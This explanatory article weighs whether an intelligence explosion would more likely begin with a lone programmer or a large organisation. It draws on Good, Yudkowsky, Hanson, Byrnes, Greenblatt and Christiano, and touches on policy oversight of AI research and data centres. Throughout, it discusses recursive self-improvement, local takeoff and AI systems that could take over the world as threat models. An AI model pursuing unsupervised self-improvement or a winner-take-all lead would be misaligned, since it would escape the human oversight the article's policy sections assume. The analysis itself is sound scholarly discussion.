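# Would an intelligence explosion come from a lone programmer or a large organisation?

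## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Nobody has observed one. People who think it possible have long disagreed about where it would start. Some expect a single programmer, or a few colleagues, to find the right design and run it on ordinary hardware. Others expect it to start inside a company or state project with many staff, a large budget and its own data centres.

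The disagreement matters for policy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to consider making companies report how far they have automated their AI research and development (R&D), and more closely overseeing the data centres where that work runs. Such rules suit a large organisation but would do little about a programmer working at home.

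### Good's argument and the basic terms

The classic statement of the idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

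Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left implicit that the process has to repeat, with each machine building the next. The ability to design a better machine also does not determine how much better it will be or how long the design will take. If each round yields less than the last, or takes longer, progress slows down instead of exploding. Good's argument has no premise about who builds the first machine.

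Researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement: an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. For example, a language model might rewrite the training code for its successor, so that the successor learns more and can write even better training code. Ord applies the term broadly, even where people do almost all of the work and where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense the loop has already begun, since AI systems have found faster ways of multiplying matrices (the basic arithmetic of neural networks) and help to write the code for new AI systems. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term more narrowly in *When AI builds itself* (2026), for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that it has not reached that point. An intelligence explosion also involves speed, and Chan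 and colleagues reserve the name for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less.

The speed of the loop depends partly on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose the first round takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The total is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 years and so on, which stays under two years however many rounds there are. If every round takes a full year, ten rounds take ten years, no matter how large the gain in each. Ord shows that capability can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and he expects something to halt any real process before that date. Turnaround time therefore matters as well as size for a group that wants to run the loop.

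Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI, measured in operations (FLOP) or number of chips. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield a more capable model. For example, a new training method might reach last year's test scores with half the chips. Economists who study the loop treat researchers and compute as two inputs to research, and they call the ease of replacing one with the other the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is high if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, and low if they have to queue to run the same large test on every idea.

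Better AI can come from better chips or better software. Chan and colleagues explain that new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a developer can put improved software to work on research almost at once. A lone programmer can't build a chip factory, so the dispute about programmers and organisations is mainly about the software route, an explosion that runs on existing chips.

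### Three questions in one

The question of where an intelligence explosion would "come from" combines three questions. The first is who finds the decisive idea, the design or training method that makes a loop of AI systems building better AI systems take off. The second is who has the chips, electricity, engineers and money to run the loop, which would take many experiments. The third is who first completes it, so that AI systems produce better and better successors without needing people. Readers can easily mistake an argument that answers one of these questions for an answer to all three.

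AI's recent history gives some reason to consider ideas and resources separately. Anthropic writes that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind current language models), arrive years apart. Between them, it says, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and the speed of that work depends largely on tools and resources. Anthropic is a large laboratory describing the kind of work it does. Even if its account is right, the next rare idea could still come from someone outside a large laboratory.

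An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A doctoral student in Lisbon, working alone, discovers a training method that makes AI systems far better at planning and interpreting experiments. The student tries it on one rented machine and posts the result online. The company with the most chips in the world reads the post the same day, but it has promised most of those chips to paying customers, and it spends three months on safety tests before it lets AI systems work on their own successors. A state laboratory with a quarter as many chips uses all of them for the new method within a week. By the time the company starts, the laboratory's systems have gone through four generations and no longer need its researchers.

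The student found the idea, the company had the most resources, and the state laboratory finished first. Whether this explosion came from a lone programmer depends on why someone is asking. A historian of science might well say that it did, but once the student's post was online, the student's address would not have helped a regulator decide which building to inspect.

If the student had kept the method secret, and the rented machine had been enough to run the whole loop, the intelligence explosion would have come from a lone programmer from start to finish. The strong form of the lone-programmer view requires an idea that one person can find and a loop that needs so little computing power, and runs so quickly, that nobody catches up. A weaker form holds only that the idea will come from an individual or a small group, which could be true even if running the loop takes a data centre.

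How much it matters who finishes first depends on how far behind everyone else falls. In a local takeoff, an intelligence explosion inside one project leaves the rest of the world far behind. Ord argues that as progress speeds up, a lag of a few months becomes a larger and larger gap in capability, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If rivals instead copy each advance within days, the explosion spreads over many groups and has no single source.

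### Between one person and a large laboratory

In this debate, a lone programmer is one person or a team of a few people, using hardware that an individual could buy or rent. A large organisation is a company or state project with at least hundreds of staff, large funding, and data centres that it owns or has under contract. The obvious current examples are frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models of their time.

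These definitions combine a number of people with an amount of hardware, but the two don't always match. A start-up of thirty people may be able to use investors' money to rent more chips than any individual could afford. An open-source community may have thousands of contributors who share code and build on open-weight models (trained AI models that anyone can download and run), but it usually has no large pool of chips and nobody who can order the members to work on one thing.

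A team of five inside a large company is the hardest case to classify. It resembles the small team of the lone-programmer view, but it can also use the company's chips, internal tools, unpublished results and specialists. If such a team had the decisive idea, both sides could say they were right, one because the team was small and the other because it had the company's chips.

Automation makes headcount an even poorer guide. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000, because each employee will direct many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A lone programmer can now use agents as a kind of staff too, but agents need compute to run, so the programmer's budget limits how many there are. Today the programmer would most likely rent them from a frontier laboratory or download an open-weight model trained by a well-funded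 group, and so would start from a large organisation's product even when working alone.

### How the dispute arose

The hope that a small team could set off an intelligence explosion took shape around 2000. Its best-known advocate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, had earlier held the opposite view. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and proposed an open-source design that a whole industry would then fill out. After Yudkowsky and others founded the non-profit Singularity Institute in July 2000, a note at the top of the document said that much of it was obsolete. A private research team might now be able to build a "seed AI", a program that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, with fewer resources than Yudkowsky had thought. In a mailing-list post that September, Yudkowsky (2000) pictured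 the whole project costing less than a typical large corporation's repairs for the Y2K date bug, but warned in the same message, "I could be big-time wrong about this". By January 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) claimed in another post to have worked out how to build the seed AI "myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers, although the steps listed at the end of the post included hiring engineers.

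The opposing case was argued most fully in late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011 ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its own tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky thought that a handful of insights into the design of minds might be enough for a small project, while Hanson thought that powerful technology accumulates from many small improvements spread across an economy. In 2011 they argued over a "brain in a box in a basement" that outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson considered this unlikely but worth somebody's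 time to guard against, and told the audience that they disagreed mainly about how local the change would be when it started, rather than how fast it might eventually go.

Large organisations now pursue the loop openly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It also reports having met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Large laboratories have clearly made some progress, but whether they will also be the ones to find any idea that may still be missing is a separate question.

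### What kinds of evidence bear on it

No intelligence explosion has been recorded, so all of the evidence is indirect. Chan and colleagues describe even the evidence on whether one is possible as preliminary and sometimes mixed. The question of who would start one adds more uncertainty.

Some of the evidence is theoretical. Conceptual arguments start from what intelligence consists of. One person might find all the principles behind it if they are few and deep, but could hardly assemble an enormous stock of knowledge and detail unaided. Nobody knows how many principles there are, and reasoning alone cannot establish the number. Economic models treat researchers and compute as inputs. Their results can depend on how easily one can replace the other (the elasticity of substitution), which economists have little data to estimate.

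Historical evidence is more solid, though it comes from a world in which people did the research. Case histories of earlier attempts at self-improving tools and programs show in detail where the work stalled, but there are only a few, and those tools and programs ran on the computers of their day. Statistics on scientific papers and patents cover millions of inventions and show what small and large teams typically produce, but an intelligence explosion might be far from typical. Researchers can also measure how much compute AI's most important inventions needed when their inventors first tested them. Those measurements help show who could find the next idea, but they are much less useful for judging who could afford to run the self-improvement loop afterwards.

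The most recent evidence comes from AI systems that already do research. Experiments on small budgets show what a person with little money can achieve, but they mostly use small models and problems that have a clear score. A gain on a small model may vanish on a large one. Records from the frontier laboratories come closest to showing the loop, but the laboratories choose what to publish. Chan and colleagues find the reporting incomplete and uneven, with much of the relevant data available only inside the companies. There are no comparable records for programmers working alone, and one who was close to succeeding might leave no public trace until after they had succeeded.

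## The argument that one programmer or a small team could do it

The case for a small team is that building a mind takes a few hard ideas and little else, so more staff and money would give a rival little advantage. Yudkowsky made this case most fully between 2011 and 2013. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, gave a new version, with figures for the computing power and labour needed.

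### Confusing is different from difficult

At the 2011 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published, an audience member asked whether government secrecy might concentrate AI in one place. Yudkowsky replied by comparing building a mind with building a star. People know that a star is difficult to build because someone would have to gather an enormous amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind seems very difficult to them because they can't think of any plan for doing it. He argued that their lack of a plan shows only that the problem is confusing, and that nobody can tell how much work will remain once the confusion is gone.

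The remaining work could still be huge, but *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* records two reasons Yudkowsky had for thinking it small. The first is the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of data. He took at least 90% of that to be junk, and the rest has to specify the whole body as well as the brain, so he considered the brain simpler than the Windows Vista operating system. The second is that chimpanzees do no science, although they have almost the same brain areas as people and about five million years of separate evolution left too little time for complex new machinery. A small change to a design can apparently make an enormous difference to what it achieves.

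Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more deep insights were missing, "definitely not one, not a thousand, probably not a hundred either". He meant insights on the scale of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. He admitted that the estimate was intuitive and hard to back with experiments. In the scenario he described, a small team finds only a few of the insights itself and combines them with everything that other scientists have published. When a questioner pointed out that researchers usually have reasons to release partial results, he answered that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish.

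The genome argument is incomplete because a short recipe can still be very hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can be hard to guess. One commenter on the partial transcript thought that a megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be harder to understand than a vast file that mostly lists parts and contains only ten. The genome limits the length of the recipe, but people could still need a century to work it out.

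### How much extra people help

Yudkowsky thought that a thousand researchers would find insights far less than a hundred times as fast as ten researchers. If they were a hundred times as fast, a large organisation would have the advantage even on a problem that needs only ten insights. The section "Returns on Population" in his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) begins with a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team". More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, about five thousand voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

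Yudkowsky counted roughly 10^18 synapses (the connections between brain cells) on the losing side and 10^14 on the winning side. He blamed the loss on the way people communicate. The players on the larger side had to put everything into words. One player could not study a position and then copy that state of mind into a hundred others, who would each examine a variation.

Kasparov's game against the World Team is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky partly conceded. Most of the voters were not strong players. According to a footnote added later, Kasparov was reading the team's discussion forum during the game, which Yudkowsky accepted "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". The team also played far better than its best members could have alone, so having many players did help.

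He claimed more broadly that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He thought the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown vastly. He offered this as the impression of someone with only a distant grasp of most fields. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013), a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that research gains more from extra time than from extra researchers, but doubts that adding researchers helps as little as he suggested.

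Perhaps extra scientists add so little because problems get harder about as fast as fields hire people, or because discoveries have to build on one another in sequence, which leaves newcomers with nothing useful to do until the next one arrives. Yudkowsky saw that either explanation would also limit an AI that spread itself over more chips. He preferred to blame human institutions. A ten-person start-up, he observed, often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. He suggested a "hero theory" to explain this, in which an organisation has room for one to five people who are allowed to be important, and everyone else senses that those places are taken. He called the mechanism "not overwhelmingly plausible" and said that this kind of sociology was not his field.

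The section was mainly meant to compare a single AI with the whole of humanity, and it supports the case for small teams less than it may seem to. If a ten-person group is the most productive unit, a corporation can set up a thousand such groups and wait for one to succeed, while a lone team has only one chance. Poor returns on extra people reduce a large organisation's advantage but don't make its size a disadvantage.

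### Why a state project might lose

A large organisation would do worse than a small team only if something went wrong inside it, and Yudkowsky's example in 2011 was government. As far as he could tell, nothing happened when a government tried to develop AI, though he allowed that this might change within a few decades. He said that officials want a progress report after two years to justify the grant, so researchers choose work that can produce one. He also said that the most senior people in the field had often become senior by spending the longest time failing to build AI. He thought the job required finding bright enough researchers, bringing them together and leaving them alone. He did not think anyone could solve it by throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at it.

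These complaints are about management, and a company that hires a few exceptional people, gives them a data centre and asks for no progress reports would avoid them all. In the partial transcript, Yudkowsky also says that governments do get results when they fund long-term research, and that their failures come from big projects to build something.

The remark about computers has held up worst. Language models improved largely because companies bought more chips and trained larger models. Anyone who still expects a small team to set off an intelligence explosion first therefore has to argue that a different kind of AI could work with far less computing power.

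### Byrnes's figures

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that one programmer or a small team could set off an intelligence explosion. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects somebody to eventually find a different learning algorithm that will. In his view, language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and today's companies are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

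Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing and is repeated across a hundred million similar units. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a small genome. People invented farming, science and rockets with that one design, which has barely changed since they lived on the African savannah. A person can learn industrial design without a research programme to adapt their brain to it, and Byrnes expects one AI design to pick up new fields in the same way.

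He gives a figure for each resource that a large organisation would normally supply:

| Resource | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power to train and run a human-level AI | About one consumer gaming graphics card (GPU) |
| Labour from "clearly relevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| Groups able to train a superintelligence once the method is known | Tens of thousands |

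The first estimate rests on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend it in the post. It amounts to at most a thousandth of the training computation used for the largest language models of 2022. GPT-4, trained around then, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. A commenter under the post estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, the training run would have cost about $13,000. In a footnote, Byrnes says he expects researchers to use ten or so H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, because a single gaming card might take many months. An individual could afford the training run with either kind of hardware.

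Only the lower part of the labour estimate's range suits a lone programmer, since thirty person-years would take one person three decades. Fifteen people could do that much work in two years. The estimate also leaves out all the work done before the new method is doing impressive things that language models can't do and many people think it is a path to human-level AI. Byrnes says that getting to that point takes a great deal of work, and that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without success. He pictures many researchers doing this earlier work by playing with toy models and publishing what they find. A small group could then do the remaining work.

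Byrnes expects the last step to be short because a brain-like AI would learn differently from a language model. Language models imitate human text, which gives them useful abilities early but, in his view, limits them to roughly existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI gets no such early abilities. He compares it to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman took very little more. By the time a brain-like AI can do original intellectual work, he argues, its developers have already solved every problem that could have stopped it. They can then make it larger and faster, or run many copies. If they get stuck on a detail, they can consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers that nobody yet knows how to put together.

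For comparison, Byrnes says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models take over AI research, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Much of that difference comes from people's experience with language models, which developers have spent years improving bit by bit. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that this story of steady improvements is somewhat misleading even for language models. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to their dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like AI would not share.

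Cheap training would also remove some of the usual reasons for a small group to grow. The group would not need investors, or early customers to pay for more chips. Byrnes thinks the developers would probably not release the AI before it became superintelligent, because an engineer could always do more good by improving it. If training were this cheap, governments would gain only a little from knowing where every large data centre is.

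But tens of thousands of capable groups would include all the large laboratories, which could run thousands of cheap experiments at once and assign far more than thirty people to the work. A small team would have to finish before these laboratories noticed, so the scenario depends heavily on the new method looking unimportant until almost the end.

### A sudden jump without self-improvement

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team wins because its AI rewrites itself. Byrnes thinks progress could be just as sudden even if the AI didn't rewrite itself. He uses a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of progress equals the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it.

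Suppose, using invented numbers, that speed is effort divided by difficulty and both start at 10, so speed is 1. In the usual story of an intelligence explosion, AI systems join the research and raise effort to 1,000. Meanwhile the easy improvements run out and difficulty rises to 100, so speed is 10. In Byrnes's story, no AI does any research and effort stays at 10, but somebody finds the right kind of algorithm, which lowers difficulty to 1 and also gives a speed of 10.

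This disagreement affects who could do it. A project that depends on adding research effort needs chips to run all its AI researchers, while a drop in difficulty helps whoever finds the algorithm. Byrnes accepts that AI systems would eventually do excellent AI research and that this would shorten the process slightly further. He says the critical part would be over by then, because an AI that good at research would be good at everything else too. Strictly speaking, most of his scenario is a sudden jump in AI capability produced by people, and an intelligence explosion begins only near the end.

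### Four objections and his answers

Byrnes lists four objections to the idea that a much more powerful kind of AI is waiting for someone to find it. The most obvious is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found it already. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear many years later than they could have, but cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also notes that a million-dollar prize had not, when he wrote, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that this didn't mean the proof must be extremely complicated.

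The comparison doesn't show who is likely to solve such a problem, and a lone programmer's chances depend on how much solving it costs. A short proof found by one mathematician with a rented model would favour the small-team view, but if finding it took thousands of AI agents in a company's data centre, that would show that large-scale computing can solve hard conceptual problems too.

Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before any alternative gets started. Byrnes disagrees, but says he will not argue the point there. Of the four objections, this one matters most to who reaches superintelligence first, because if he is wrong, the frontier laboratories are already on the right path and a programmer with one graphics card is not. As an example of what AI still lacked in 2025, he wrote that no AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a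 billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

Byrnes had changed his view only slightly by early 2026. In an interview, he said he supposed that language models could do more than he would have guessed. He had stopped predicting that they would "plateau", because chess programs also keep getting better at chess. He still thought they would always fall short of people in some respects. He said that millions of them, sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new training data, would not build up new sciences from nothing as humanity did. Nobody can run that experiment, and language models that would fail it could still be good enough at AI research to start an intelligence explosion.

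Byrnes answers the objection that a new approach would be just another variety of machine learning by saying that varieties can differ enormously. He gives the small example of measurements from 2020 in which two neural network designs gained different amounts from the same computing power. A commenter under the post drew the opposite lesson from later designs, several of which match the Transformer without clearly beating it. This suggests that most gains come from scale whatever the design. The same commenter cited a neuroscientist who thinks that machine learning has already uncovered much of how the cortex works. The brain does prove that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but if the neuroscientist is right, the large laboratories may already have something close to it.

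The last objection on Byrnes's list is that AI agents will discover the new approach themselves. He expects language models to remain helpful tools, like search engines or programming libraries. That prediction looks less safe now that OpenAI reports having an automated research intern. Byrnes adds that he doesn't much care who makes the discovery, since the danger he studies comes afterwards. But it matters a great deal for the dispute about programmers and organisations, because if agents make the discovery, whoever can run the most agents is more likely to have it first.

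### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a more detailed challenge in a comment under Byrnes's post. Greenblatt argued that inventors nearly always get a poor version of a technology before a good one. The first brain-like AI would be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times the computing power of a human brain, so only someone with a large cluster of chips could make it useful. On this view, a well-funded group would be using a cruder version of the technology to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) examines how much AI systems would gain from further scaling once they match the best people.

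Greenblatt also denied that a simple core implies quick development. A thirty-page guide could explain most of what makes modern language models work, yet they took many years of research. Even AlphaZero took time to pass through the human range, and Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player would take something like 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If Byrnes is right that the starting point is one gaming card, that means 30 to 300 cards, which is more than most individuals own but far less than a frontier laboratory has. This part of the objection implies a slower jump but doesn't rule out a small company making it.

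Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain might combine twenty separate innovations. A team that had found only a few of them would have an AI that was expensive to run or no cleverer than an unskilled worker, and would still need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a part can be useful to an animal without making an AI impressive. He said that until nearly all the parts are in place, language models will be better at everything the system can do, so nobody will pay attention to it. A third commenter agreed with Byrnes and compared the problem to building a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may get no movement until the last piece goes in.

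Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagreed about combining old and new methods. Greenblatt expected developers to add imitation of human text to a brain-like system because it would give them useful results sooner. Byrnes thought it would get in the way, like a student's habit of repeating whatever the teacher says instead of asking what it means. He compared language models to the decent Go programs that DeepMind's AlphaGo overtook with a different method. Greenblatt pointed out that, by this comparison, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and a new method would then beat the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That description fits a laboratory with a data centre much better than it fits a lone programmer.

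### A 3% chance, and what a 2:1 update means

In a separate comment, Greenblatt gave a probability of about 3% to the classic scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The estimate covers only cases in which no larger group has built powerful AI first, and it assumes that other developers are not holding back for a long period, for example because of government rules. It was a personal judgement, and Greenblatt would have gone slightly higher out of respect for people who think the scenario more likely.

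Byrnes's forecast allows up to two years, so Greenblatt's 3% does not apply directly to it. If five people took eight months on ten H100s, Byrnes would be right, but the event Greenblatt described would not have happened. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. That figure covers jumps by anyone, including the largest companies.

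Greenblatt thought that the huge investment in AI counted against the small-team view by a factor of about 2 to 1, though he did not consider the view refuted. If AI improves gradually, it should earn money and attract investors long before it becomes superintelligent. The small-team view implies little about earlier systems, and Yudkowsky had expected them to have no great economic effect. A factor of 2 to 1 means that the investment boom was twice as likely under the gradual view as under the small-team view, for instance 60% rather than 30%.

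Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. For someone who considered the two views equally likely, the boom moves the odds on the sudden view from 1:1 to 1:2, and its probability falls from 50% to 33%. Someone who was 90% sure of it moves from 9:1 to 9:2 and is still 82% sure. A sceptic who gave it 10% moves from 1:9 to 1:18, or about 5%. Investment alone therefore gives a convinced believer little reason to change sides, and most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and the believers must come from what they already believed.

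On both views, a boom that is already under way will probably continue for a while. Further spending is therefore only weak evidence for either view, and each new data centre does not justify halving the odds again. The boom is even weaker evidence against Byrnes, who wrote when it was well advanced and expects language models to become better, cheaper and more widespread anyway.

Stronger evidence would have to come from the research that Byrnes is worried about, but if he is right, there will be very little of it to see. In the 2026 interview, he compared language models to aeroplanes and the next kind of AI to a rocket. A new heat tile for a rocket does not make aeroplanes fly better, and people who care only about aeroplanes will see no use for it. Similarly, an obscure project on a code-sharing site could be important to the next kind of AI without improving language models, but it would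 look the same as hundreds of projects that will never lead anywhere.

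## The argument that it takes a large organisation

People who expect an intelligence explosion to come from a large organisation give different reasons. Robin Hanson thinks capability builds up from many modest improvements, far more than a small project could make. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks investors would find any valuable route and invest heavily in it before a small team could finish. The blogger Chris Hallquist suspects the idea of a lone genius appeals to people because they misremember how science works. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), thinks the size of the successful project depends on the technical route.

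### Why Hanson expected UberTool to fail

Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, relies on tools that help improve other tools. A better lathe might help make a better drill, which might help make the next lathe. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. In the posts he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson wrote that such bursts usually run out soon, and he counted only three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to spend millions of dollars to cause another. It will sell a few minor patents and keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers.

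Hanson objected that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. UberTool's secrecy would cut it off from that community. The closest real attempt at such a plan that he knew of was the laboratory of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which had excellent ideas very early but did not become radically productive. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference to it.

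Yudkowsky replied that such a company would need an invention on the scale of animal brains or human brains, and that even one on the scale of farming would not be enough. He added that he would distrust an UberTool whose managers talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in the plan would not act that way.

Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the others. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when early wins bring resources for later ones. It shrinks when competitors can see what the others are doing, follow shared standards or need parts from one another. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily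 by the time farming and industry arose.

Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added several, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought such factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's laboratory did not. Hanson was not sure he understood "recursivity", and could not see why AI systems would build on their own gains any better than a team of human toolmakers does.

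Published papers and open-weight models let a lone programmer start from other people's work, but the programmer's own advances can leak just as easily to companies with more chips. Recursive self-improvement can help the programmer only if it runs fast enough on a small budget to outpace copying by those companies.

### A blacksmith inventing industry

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, when Bostrom's book appeared. Bostrom described a single project whose AI system at first depends on other people's work to improve. It then reaches a "crossover", after which most of its improvement comes from its own efforts, and it eventually matches the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom thought this rise would more likely take minutes to years than decades.

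Hanson asked how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at improving software than everyone else put together. Other people also use software to improve software, so they benefit from the same feedback. A project that keeps its gains secret stops others from building on them, but it also gives up the income from selling them. In *Superintelligence 7*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Grace (2014) adds that most improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world improves about as fast as the project during that period.

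Hanson's question rests on his view of intelligence as skill at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised modules. He argues that a system that innovates much better across a wide range of tasks needs better versions of thousands of these modules, and that nobody can improve them all by working in one place. He imagined someone in the year 1000 hearing that a powerful thing called industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. In a passage Grace quotes, Hanson recalls that in nine years of AI research he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices.

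One reader objected that a new way of looking at a problem can reorganise things that already exist, and gave the shipping container as an example. The businessman Malcom McLean invented no new ship, truck or port, but his use of containers changed how world trade was organised. The example also supports Hanson, because the container was of little use until ports and shipping lines around the world had adapted to it. An AI that needed no such cooperation would better support the reader's objection.

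Language models have supported only part of Hanson's view. Their developers used a single training process on a vast amount of text to give the same model skills in translation, programming and law, rather than building thousands of modules one by one. Hanson's suggestion that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" now looks much too slow. But the training process worked well only with amounts of data and computing power that few organisations could afford. Large companies therefore took the lead, though mostly for a different reason from the one he had stressed.

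Hanson's argument rules out a single large project as well as the lone programmer. He thought the work required far more innovation than projects the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so by his reasoning a frontier laboratory with a few thousand staff would also be too small. If he is right, many firms that trade with and copy one another would speed up together, and no single organisation would be the source.

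### Investors would get there first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives a reason to expect the leaders to be large that does not depend on how many insights are missing. He thinks a continuous acceleration spread much more widely is more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. Like Greenblatt, he expects somebody to make a slightly worse version of a technology first, because that is usually easier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal.

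Christiano makes the argument more specific by adding money, in a passage he and Yudkowsky argued over (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Suppose somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody else to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have had six months of absurd profits.

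This argument can be applied to a lone programmer with $100,000. If that is enough for the final system, $50,000 should have bought an extremely profitable system half a year earlier, and perhaps $25,000 a fairly profitable system half a year before that. Investors who noticed those profits would have put millions into the method long before the programmer had saved up the full amount. In *Takeoff speeds* terms, the acceleration would already be under way when the programmer joined it.

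In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the point with a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. The company designs better and better products but sells almost none until its chief executive notices the omission, and then sales jump to millions of units overnight. A jump that large is possible only because the company spent years ignoring an obvious way to make money. AI companies look hard for such opportunities, so they would adopt any trivial change that made their product ten times better.

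Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that an almost-finished invention is almost as valuable as a finished one. A system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have less than 95% of the ability of one built on all 20. He could think of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

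He also compares self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations only about one neutron is left for every 22,000 at the start. If they produce 1,001, there are about 22,000 neutrons for every one at the start after the same number of generations. Similarly, an AI just below the threshold for sustained self-improvement might earn very little and attract no investors, while a slightly better one might improve rapidly.

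Alexander doubts that AI research has such a sharp threshold. In laboratories, interns already do much of the work but need a brilliant professor for some problems, so an AI could do two-thirds of the research without being able to do all of it. Christiano similarly expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. A company that uses the mediocre kind gets faster research and something to sell, and it can spend the proceeds on more chips.

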